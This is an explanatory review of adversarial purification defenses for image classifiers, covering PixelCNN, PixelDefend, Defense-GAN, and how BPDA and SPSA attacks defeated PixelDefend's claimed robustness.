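A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 255. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced PixelCNN, which predicts these values one at a time, row by row. Within each pixel, it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities, one for each value the color could take.

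PixelCNN must predict each value without using that value or any later one. Ordinary convolutional filters cover pixels on all sides, so PixelCNN masks its filters by setting to zero any weights that would let such information through.

The network can score an existing image in a single pass because all the values are already known. The design in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) takes an N × N × 3 image and outputs N × N × 3 × 256 probabilities, or 786,432 for a CIFAR-10 image. Generating a new image is much slower because the network needs each value before it can predict the next. PixelDefend's detector only scores images, but its purifier works through the image one value at a time, much like generation.

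The probability of a whole image is the product of the probabilities predicted for its 3,072 actual values. This is an inconveniently small number, so researchers usually report bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / 3072

This is the average number of bits that a compression program based on the model would need for each color value. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8. On CIFAR-10 test images, the PixelCNN of van den Oord and colleagues scored 3.14, and *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) improved this to 2.92. A lower score means a higher probability. An image that scores 0.1 higher than another takes 307 more bits, so it is less probable by a factor of about 10⁹².

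Song and colleagues adapted the PixelCNN++ code but went back to the original PixelCNN's way of treating the 256 pixel values as unrelated categories, which means the model has to learn from data that 127 and 128 are neighbors. In PixelCNN++, Salimans and colleagues had replaced the categories with a smooth curve over the values. Clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension under Song and colleagues' model.

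Most of a PixelCNN's score reflects how well nearby pixels predict one another. Salimans and colleagues restricted one model to an 11 × 5 block of pixels above the current one and five pixels to its left. It still scored 3.11 bits, slightly better than the original PixelCNN, although images from models restricted this way lacked global structure. This helps explain why these models are so sensitive to small perturbations, which disturb the relations between neighboring pixels. It also means a high probability doesn't guarantee a natural-looking image.

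### Flagging improbable images

To decide whether an input x′ is abnormal, Song and colleagues rank its probability among those of the N training images and compute a p-value:

p = (1 + number of training images xᵢ with p(xᵢ) ≤ p(x′)) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than x′, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. For inputs from the same distribution as the training images, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a detector that rejects inputs with p-values below 0.01 should reject about 1% of clean images. MagNet's detectors control false positives in a similar way, by setting a threshold on reconstruction error.

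Song and colleagues call these p-values exact. Strictly, they are exact only if the model fits training images and new images equally well, but a model usually fits its training images a little better. For example, the PixelCNN of van den Oord and colleagues scored 3.08 bits on training images and 3.14 on test images. This difference seems to have had little effect on PixelDefend's p-values, since those of clean test images were close to evenly spread.

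The test works on a single image, whereas an earlier statistical test by Grosse and colleagues needed many suspicious inputs. Song and colleagues tried it on images attacked with a budget of 8 out of 255. It separated FGSM and BIM images from clean ones most clearly. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, which usually contain smaller changes, were harder to detect but still had noticeably low p-values. The test flags only images that are less probable than usual, because more probable ones get high p-values.

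Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that PixelDefend uses a single model for both jobs that MagNet divides between its detectors and its reformer.

### Random noise and the low-probability hypothesis

Song and colleagues also added a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every color value. This raised 9,874 of 10,000 test images above 4.5 bits per dimension, a level that only 175 clean images exceeded. But their ResNet classifier still labeled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones.

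Any density model would give the noisy images low probabilities. Each noise value is one of 17 equally likely numbers, so specifying one takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits. Because the noise is unpredictable, noisy images must average at least 4.09 bits per dimension under any model. The low probability reflects how much random detail the images contain, and a classifier may ignore that detail.

Song and colleagues replied that resistance to noise comes from the classifier's design and that the data don't guarantee it. To show this, they defined a second classifier that copies the ResNet's label when an image scores below 4.5 bits and otherwise picks a label at random. They calculated that it would be 90.6% accurate on clean images but only 11.0% accurate on noisy ones.

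This shows that a classifier can do well on clean images and still fail where the data have low probability, but not that low probability explains the failures of real classifiers. The ResNet also had almost no training images from the noisy region, yet it did well there, whereas FGSM with the same limit on perturbation size reduced its accuracy to 15%.

### Purification as an optimization problem

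Song and colleagues define the purified image as the most probable one near the input:

maximize p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x′‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The limit ε_defend is meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows. If ε_defend is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the clean original is one of the candidates, but it is not the solution if another candidate is more probable.

The same problem follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a clean image x given the input x′ is proportional to p(x) · p(x′ | x). If all perturbations within the limit are equally likely, the second factor is constant for every image within range, and the best guess at the clean image is the one with the highest p(x). An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, so this guess can be badly wrong.

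*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayesian form to handle attacks that blur an image, cover part of it or distort its shape. These attacks can change individual pixels by far more than PixelDefend can undo with a small ε_defend. NAPPure estimates the clean image and the details of the alteration together, using a diffusion model for p(x), but the defender has to know the type of alteration in advance. On traffic signs it averaged 70.8% robust accuracy against the three kinds of attack, compared with 43.2% for ordinary purification. According to Nan and colleagues, purification typically works by raising an image's likelihood, as in Song and colleagues' formulation, but now mostly uses diffusion models instead of PixelCNN.

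Solving the problem exactly is infeasible. With ε_defend = 16, each of the 3,072 values has up to 33 options, so there are up to about 10⁴⁶⁶⁵ candidate images. Song and colleagues tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based method, on ten images attacked with FGSM, using 100 random starting points for each. Most attempts ended with an image less probable than the attacked one. They attributed this to PixelCNN's probabilities varying so unevenly between nearby images that the local gradient is a poor guide to where probability is high.

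Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, also look for a nearby local maximum of the density, but they smooth the density first. They train a network on images with added Gaussian noise to estimate the gradient of the log-density, called the score. Their purifier searches near the input for an image that the model, on average, reconstructs well after noise is added. It also favors flat regions, because errors in the learned score can create sharp false optima. Under certain assumptions, Hoang and colleagues prove that the result approaches a local maximum of the density as the noise shrinks.

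### The greedy algorithm

Song and colleagues instead chose the values one at a time, in the order in which PixelCNN predicts them:

1. Start with x* as a copy of the input x′.
2. Go to the next color value. If it is v in the input, allow the whole numbers from v − ε_defend to v + ε_defend, cut off at 0 and 255.
3. Run PixelCNN on x* to get the probabilities of the 256 possible values, given the values already chosen.
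4. Write the most probable allowed value into x* and return to step 2 until no values remain.

Suppose a red value in the input is 120 and ε_defend is 16, so the allowed range is 104 to 136. PixelCNN may give the highest probability to 98, but that is out of range, so the algorithm picks the most likely of the 33 allowed values, say 109. PixelCNN then predicts the pixel's green value from a red value of 109 instead of 120, and its predictions for later pixels shift as well. The allowed range for each later value is still centered on its original value in the input, so no value can move by more than 16.

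The algorithm doesn't always find the most probable image, because it never revisits a choice. In an image with only two values, for example, the first might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the most likely second value has probability 0.3, and after B it has probability 0.9. The greedy algorithm picks A and ends with 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. On the ten test images, the greedy algorithm still raised the probability much more reliably than L-BFGS-B did. The purified images remained less probable than clean ones.

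Because the order is fixed, the algorithm also corrects the top of the image with very little information. It has no context for the first value, so it picks whichever allowed value is most common in that position. *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples* replaces the row-by-row order with a Hilbert curve, a winding path on which successive pixels are always adjacent, to make better use of the correlations between neighboring pixels.

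A simple implementation would run the whole network 3,072 times for each image. In *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) found that most of this computation is repeated. They stored intermediate results to make generation with PixelCNN++ up to 183 times faster. With their method, PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card, or the 10,000-image test set in about 46 minutes.

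### Choosing how far to move

The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget and has to guess it. Song and colleagues deliberately guessed high, using ε_defend = 16 on CIFAR-10 against attacks with budgets of 2, 8 and 16. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that ε_defend should ideally equal the attacker's budget.

If the guess is high, the purified image can end up farther from the original than the attacked image was. Suppose a value was 112 in the original and an attack with a budget of 8 raised it to 120. A purifier that can change each value by up to 16 may return it to 112, but it may also raise it to 136. The L∞ distance from the original can then be 24, three times the attacker's budget.

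Unlike an exact projection, PixelDefend also changes clean images, because a pixel's actual value is often not the most likely one within the allowed range. Song and colleagues note that a very large ε_defend would turn every input into the same highly probable image, so the classifier would misclassify most of them.

To limit this damage, they proposed adaptive PixelDefend, which is meant to leave an image unchanged if it is already probable enough. Their description reverses the rule, setting ε_defend to zero when the image's probability is below a threshold. They presumably meant when BPD(x′) is below the threshold, since the appendix gives the thresholds in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher probability.

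The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 3.2 bits. Clean test images average 3.0, so under this reading a typical clean image reaches the classifier unchanged, as does any adversarial image that scores below 3.2. Song and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation images using the attacks in their tests, and they acknowledged that this version is no longer strictly independent of the attack.

### Results against attacks on the classifier

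The table shows ResNet accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8. Song and colleagues computed all the attacks on the classifier alone, without accounting for the purifier. Feature squeezing is a simple defense that reduces the number of color levels and smooths the image slightly.

| Defense | No attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
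| Feature squeezing | 84 | 20 | 0 | 75 | 78 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| FGSM training and PixelDefend | 88 | 68 | 69 | 85 | 84 |
| FGSM training and adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 |

Song and colleagues compared the defenses by their accuracy under the attack that lowered it the most. PixelDefend scored 46% with the ordinary ResNet, and the adaptive version scored 70% with a ResNet trained on FGSM examples. The best defense without PixelDefend, adversarial training with BIM, scored 32%.

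PixelDefend lowered the ordinary ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The adaptive combination kept 90%, more than the BIM-trained network's 87%. It beat ordinary PixelDefend with the same FGSM-trained network mainly in clean accuracy, and their scores under the strongest attack differed by only a point or two.

The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results are weak evidence that the probability model helped, because feature squeezing, which uses no model of images, did about as well against those two attacks. Both attacks look for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can move it back. FGSM and BIM used more of the allowed perturbation, and PixelDefend did much better than feature squeezing against them.

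Combining PixelDefend with FGSM training worked better than using either alone. With FGSM training alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero under DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Song and colleagues suggest that PixelDefend removes only part of the perturbation and that an adversarially trained network tolerates the rest better. Accuracy also depended on the classifier. With the same purifier, a normally trained VGG, another standard image classifier, scored 61% under the strongest attack, 15 points more than the ResNet.

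PixelDefend helped more at larger attack budgets. At a budget of 2, an ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend scored 71% under the strongest attack, while BIM training alone scored 74%. At a budget of 16, the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend scored 24% and PixelDefend combined with FGSM training scored 56%, while the best other defense scored 6%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, adding PixelDefend raised the best score from 76% to 85% at a budget of 8 and from 63% to 84% at a budget of 25.

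The 32% baseline was weak. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at the same CIFAR-10 budget for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues trained at the budget they tested, whereas Song and colleagues drew their training budgets at random, many of them well below 8. Even under oblivious attack, PixelDefend with the ordinary ResNet did not exceed 47%, although it did with the VGG.

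### The case against an end-to-end attack

Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the purifier and classifier together. They thought adversarial examples for the whole system would generally be hard to find, and gave three reasons.

The PixelDefend paper reports a failed attempt to attack the defense by writing out its long sequence of steps as one differentiable network and running BIM on it. The network was so deep that the gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about ten hours for 100 images.

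When an attack returns the image it started from, that is evidence of a broken attack rather than a strong defense. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient moves a pixel by a full step. The images could stay unchanged only if the gradient had reached zero in the computer's arithmetic. This can easily happen in such a long chain of steps. If each of 3,072 steps shrank the gradient by 5%, it would end at about 10⁻⁶⁸ of its original size, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computing time doesn't add much protection either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

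Song and colleagues also argued that gradient-based attacks on PixelDefend should struggle, because L-BFGS-B, a gradient method, had failed to find more probable images. But L-BFGS-B was used for the purifier's task of raising an image's probability. An attacker doesn't have to find the most probable image, because the greedy algorithm does the purifying, and only needs an input that the classifier gets wrong afterward.

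Their last argument was that PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately and share no parameters. The direction that makes an image more probable should therefore be largely unrelated to the direction that makes the classifier wrong, and it should be hard to find a perturbation that fools both.

But unrelated directions don't hinder the attacker much. If the two directions are at right angles, a step halfway between them achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the effect of a full step in each. The attacker would be seriously hindered only if the directions were nearly opposite. Meng and Chen also trained MagNet's autoencoders separately from the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner still fooled the two together.

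Song and colleagues promised to release their code and welcomed attacks from other researchers. Athalye and colleagues soon developed an attack that reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9% at the same perturbation budget.

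## How PixelDefend was attacked without its gradients

Song and colleagues' own attack on PixelDefend failed because the gradient vanished inside the purifier. Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need that gradient. They ran the real purifier at every step but computed the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. At about the same time, Uesato and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defeated PixelDefend by estimating the gradient from the system's outputs alone.

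### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated, or useless, gradients:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defense includes a step such as rounding or JPEG compression, which has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients occur when the defense draws random numbers, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next.
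- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defense runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. The whole computation then behaves like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back.

Athalye and colleagues class PixelDefend among defenses with vanishing or exploding gradients, because its purifier chooses 3,072 color values in sequence and each choice depends on the earlier ones. PixelDefend also has a shattered gradient because its greedy algorithm outputs whole numbers, so Song and colleagues had to build a differentiable version before they could attack it with the basic iterative method (BIM).

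Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and defeated six of those completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack covering many random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings, which reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

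### The warning signs

Obfuscated gradients are often unintentional, so Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defender can look for:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else.
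- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Song and colleagues' results already showed something close to the black-box sign. BIM on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 46%, while their end-to-end attack, which used more information, had no effect.

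The absence of these signs doesn't show that a defense is robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a test for defenses to pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that the items on their own, longer checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient."

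A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that is known to have a solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) replace only a classifier's last layer. For each test image, they train the new layer to separate points well inside the perturbation budget from one or more points on its edge. The edge points are then adversarial examples by construction, and an attack that can't find any is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

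### Replacing the purifier's derivative

The attack on PixelDefend used BPDA, short for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for the whole system is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of the purifier's derivatives. The factor on the right is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. Only J is a problem. But g(x) ≈ x for a good purifier, and the derivative of the function that returns x unchanged is the identity matrix. Putting the identity in place of J gives

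∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker therefore purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the unpurified image. With PGD, the attack is a short loop:

1. Start with x′ at or near the original image x.
2. Run the real purifier to get u = g(x′).
3. Compute the classifier's gradient at u, v = ∇ᵤL(f(u), y).
4. Update x′ to Π(x′ + α · sign(v)), where Π keeps it within the budget around x.
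5. Stop if the classifier now gets g(x′) wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

A function can stay close to x even where its derivative is far from 1. Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten. It turns both 102 and 103 into 100, so its derivative there is zero and an attack that uses the exact gradient never changes the pixel. Over a wider range, however, the output rises as fast as the input, as it would under the identity function. BPDA uses the identity's derivative, so if a higher value would raise the loss, it keeps increasing the pixel until it passes 105 and the output jumps to 110.

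The identity function only partly approximates how PixelDefend's output changes with its input. When PixelCNN's most probable value for a pixel lies outside the allowed range, the greedy algorithm typically picks the nearest end of the range, which moves exactly with the input. When that value lies inside the range, a small change to the pixel has no direct effect on the output. PixelDefend can also change each value by up to 16, twice the attacker's limit of 8, so g(x) ≈ x can hold even if the purifier removes the whole perturbation. It took an experiment to determine whether BPDA would work.

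Step 2 must use the real purifier. If the identity replaced g there too, the loop would become an oblivious attack on the bare classifier, the kind PixelDefend had already been tested against. Such an attack doesn't account for the purifier undoing its changes. With the real purifier, the gradient is computed at the image the classifier actually receives, so the attack keeps changing the input until the error survives purification. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both places was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

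BPDA often takes more steps than an exact gradient attack because its approximate gradient is partly wrong at each step. Suppose all the entries of the true gradient are the same size and the approximation gets the sign right for 60% of them. The correct 60% raise the loss and the other 40% lower it, so a step raises the loss only a fifth as much as an exact one would. If the errors vary from step to step, they tend to average out, and about five times as many steps produce the same increase. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps across their attacks. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues reported, 1,000 purifications take under five minutes, compared with about six minutes per image for the failed attack through the unrolled network.

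### What remained of the defense

Under BPDA with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), PixelDefend had 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had claimed. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

The two figures come from somewhat different systems. Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++ instead of PixelCNN because a trained model was available, and converted its smooth curves into 256 separate probabilities for the greedy algorithm to use. They also used a different ResNet as the classifier, with 95% clean accuracy. PixelCNN++ models images slightly better than PixelCNN, so the substitution probably didn't weaken the defense.

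Song and colleagues got their best results by combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tested a similar combination and found that adding PixelDefend to a network trained on PGD examples with Mądry and colleagues' method made it no more robust. Adversarial training has held up much better than the purifiers of that period. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and reduces clean accuracy, and that its robustness doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

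### When the identity is a poor substitute

BPDA with the identity became a standard test for new purifiers, and Hoang and colleagues used it in 2026 to evaluate PurSAMERE. But a defense can withstand it simply because the identity approximates the purifier badly. Wang and colleagues found that BPDA worked fairly well against smoothing filters and JPEG compression, which left clean images almost unchanged, but was much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which altered even clean images considerably.

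An attacker who can compute the exact gradient may do better than one who uses BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) retested three purifiers whose designers had treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. With gradients computed directly through the whole defense, accuracy fell to 33.5% for ADP, 24.1% for GDMP and 0% for DISCO. BPDA had succeeded less often against all three. Tramèr and colleagues had described the underlying mistake in 2020, when nearly all new defenses already came with adaptive tests. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

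### Estimating the gradient from random changes

Uesato and colleagues, who included PixelCNN's co-inventor Aaron van den Oord, used a method that doesn't involve the purifier's derivative at all. It is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, and dates from 1992. The attacker picks a random direction v by setting each of its entries to +1 or −1, then runs the complete system on two images, one a small step s along v and the other the same step in the opposite direction. If ℓ(x) is the loss of the complete system, the estimate for color value i is

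ĝᵢ = [ℓ(x + sv) − ℓ(x − sv)] / (2s·vᵢ)

For small s, the numerator is about 2s times the sum of all the partial derivatives of ℓ, each multiplied by its entry in v. Dividing by 2s·vᵢ leaves the derivative for value i, plus all the other derivatives with random signs. Over many random directions these other terms cancel, so the average approaches the true derivative.

If all 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the noise in a single estimate of a derivative is about √3,071 ≈ 55 times the derivative itself. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates for each step, which reduces the noise to about 0.6 times the derivative.

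This takes a lot of computing. As the algorithm is written, each estimate requires two runs of the defense, so the maximum of 100 steps comes to about 1.6 million runs per image. At 3.6 images per second, that would take the greedy purifier more than five days. Uesato and colleagues therefore replaced the greedy algorithm with a faster, gradient-based version of PixelDefend, and even then could afford to attack only 100 images. (Many of their attacks, on various defenses, finished in fewer than ten steps.)

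Uesato and colleagues' version of PixelDefend had 75% accuracy under the strongest oblivious attack they tried, compared with 46% in the original tests. SPSA reduced accuracy to 10% at a budget of 8. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 images, and they acknowledge that a search using more computation might find further adversarial examples.

SPSA can also be used to check for obfuscated gradients, since an attack that has to estimate the gradient should rarely beat one that computes it. On an adversarially trained network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. On PixelDefend, SPSA did better than the gradient attack through the purifier, which had achieved nothing.

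Uesato and colleagues needed only ordinary PGD to reduce the guided denoiser's ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 0%. They limited perturbations to 2/255, half the limit that Athalye and Carlini used.

### The three reasons for expecting attacks to fail

BPDA and SPSA both succeeded against PixelDefend without differentiating through the whole purifier. Song and colleagues were right that the gradients vanish when one does so, and Uesato and colleagues agreed that such an attack is impractical.

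The claim that gradient methods cannot raise an image's probability does not hold for every model. Uesato and colleagues found that gradient descent could raise it after they replaced PixelCNN's 256 separate categories with smooth curves, as in PixelCNN++. Their faster version of PixelDefend relies on this.

The remaining argument was that PixelCNN and the classifier share no parameters, so an attacker would struggle to fool both. Uesato and colleagues tested this on a detector that rejects improbable images. With a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, it rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.7% of images from an oblivious PGD attack at a budget of 8. They then added the image's improbability to the attack's objective:

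minimize ℓ(x′) − λ log p(x′)

Here ℓ is the margin by which the correct label's logit exceeds the highest other logit, and λ sets the weight on probability. Ordinary PGD on this objective produced images that the classifier mislabeled and the detector never rejected. PixelCNN assigned them higher probability than the clean photographs they came from.

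## Defense-GAN: searching a generator's latent space at test time

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator on clean images and purifies each input by searching for the generated image that most resembles it. Its output is therefore limited to images the generator can produce, whereas PixelDefend, presented at the same conference, can output any image close enough to its input. Of the five main systems, Defense-GAN comes closest to literal projection.

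### The search

For an input x, the ideal purifier would solve

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² over all latent codes z

and give the classifier G(z*), where z* is the best code. Since G is a neural network, no formula gives the solution, and Defense-GAN approximates it by gradient descent:

1. Draw a random latent code z₀.
2. Take L steps of the form zₗ₊₁ = zₗ − η ∇_z ‖G(zₗ) − x‖₂², where η is the step size.
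3. Do the same from R random codes in total, and keep the final code with the smallest error as z*.
4. Classify G(z*).

The generator's weights stay fixed, and only the code changes. In most tests L was 200 and R was 10, so purifying one image took 2,000 gradient steps.

Several starts are necessary because the error has many local minima. A search that begins at a code for a 4 may end at the 4 that looks most like the input, even if the input is a 9. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) offers some theoretical support by proving that a form of gradient descent finds the best code when the generator's weights are random, but it leaves open how to model the weights of a trained generator.

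Bora and colleagues introduced this kind of search in 2017 for compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from a small number of measurements. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), the search typically needs hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts.

Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably than the original GAN. Its discriminator D gives each image a score instead of a probability. D learns to maximize the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones, and G learns to minimize this difference.

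### The ideal case

The theoretical argument for Defense-GAN concerns clean images. If the generator has enough capacity and its training converges to the true distribution of the data, then

E[ min_z ‖G_t(z) − x‖₂ ] → 0

where G_t is the generator after t training steps and the average is over clean images x. In the limit, nearly every clean image has a code that reproduces it almost exactly, so purification shouldn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

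This result applies to the best code, which the search may not find, and to a perfectly trained generator, which doesn't exist in practice. It also doesn't cover attacked images. Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesized that the search would reduce the perturbation in those images, because perturbations follow a different distribution from the training images.

Even perfect projection guarantees little at the budgets tested, since it can up to double an attacked image's distance from the original. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 on a 784-pixel image, so the purified image could be up to 16.8 from the original. Carlini and Wagner needed an L2 distance of only about 2 to fool undefended MNIST classifiers.

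### Results on digits, clothes and faces

Samangouei and colleagues describe their main tests as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier, the purifier and even the random starting codes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifier A, one of their four classifiers. They trained the defended version on the generator's reconstructions. The FGSM budget is 0.3 throughout.

| Dataset | No attack, no defense | FGSM, no defense | FGSM, Defense-GAN | Carlini-Wagner L2, no defense | Carlini-Wagner L2, Defense-GAN |
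|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7 | 21.7 | 98.8 | 14.1 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.4 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 7.6 | 89.6 |
| CelebA | 96.5 | 8.7 | 92.6 | 4.6 | 82.1 |

On MNIST, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack was within a percentage point of the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images. Accuracy dropped more on the other two datasets. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the classifier had to tell men from women, so guessing would score about 50%. Another classifier, B, scored 74.7% on CelebA under the Carlini-Wagner attack. These searches used only two random starts per image.

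Both attacks were weaker than they could have been. FGSM takes a single step, and Samangouei and colleagues didn't test the iterative version. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 steps with its constant c fixed at 100, instead of searching for a good value for each image. It left the undefended MNIST classifier with 14.1% accuracy, whereas in Meng and Chen's tests the same attack had reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

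In Defense-GAN's black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 images and on synthetic images labeled by querying the target, then ran FGSM on the substitute. Across eight pairs of target and substitute, accuracy with Defense-GAN was 88.4% to 93.6% on MNIST, but only 37.2% to 58.6% on Fashion-MNIST. A classifier trained on FGSM examples was more accurate in six of the eight Fashion-MNIST pairs, though it was trained on the same attack and perturbation size used in the test.

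Samangouei and colleagues attribute the poor Fashion-MNIST results to the large budget, which makes the clothes hard to recognize even for people. If so, many of these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.4% with a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.3 and a longer search.

### Choosing the number of starts and steps

The number of random starts had a large effect. The next table shows percent accuracy on MNIST and the average time to purify an image, with L = 100. The attack is black-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

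| Random starts R | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.4 | 86.2 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| FGSM | 53.3 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Seconds per image | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

With one start, the classifier mislabeled about 30% of clean digits, so most of the gain comes from better searching, not from countering attacks. If each start independently had a 70% chance of success on every image, two starts would succeed on 91% of images and five on 99.8%. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that some digits are hard to find from almost any starting point.

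More steps also helped, but only up to a point. These are the corresponding accuracies with R = 10:

| Steps L | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 92.7 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 79.6 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 40.4 | 44.1 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 53.4 |

(The setting L = 100, R = 10 appears in both tables with slightly different results, so differences of less than a point mean little.)

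On clean digits, accuracy kept rising with the number of steps. On attacked digits it peaked at about 400 steps and then fell, because a long search begins to reproduce the perturbation. The objective itself rewards this. For an attacked image x + δ, the error is

‖G(z) − (x + δ)‖² = ‖G(z) − x‖² − 2δ·(G(z) − x) + ‖δ‖²

The last term is constant. The middle term lowers the error of any generated image that differs from the clean one in the direction of δ, so a thorough search copies as much of the perturbation as the generator can produce.

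Stopping early limits the copying because gradient descent fits features that respond strongly to the code within a few steps, but fits weak ones slowly. If each step closes 0.1% of the remaining gap for some weak feature, the search has fitted about 10% of it after 100 steps, 33% after 400 and 80% after 1,600. But the search fits faint details of the digit in the same way as faint parts of the perturbation, which would explain why the extra steps helped on clean images and hurt on attacked ones.

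The best value of L therefore depends on the dataset and on whether the classifier is being attacked. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

For the same total number of steps, using more random starts worked better than running each start for longer. Twenty starts of 100 steps gave 94.6% accuracy on attacked digits, while ten starts of 200 steps gave 92.1%. The twenty shorter runs also took less time, because the starts are independent and a graphics card can run them in parallel.

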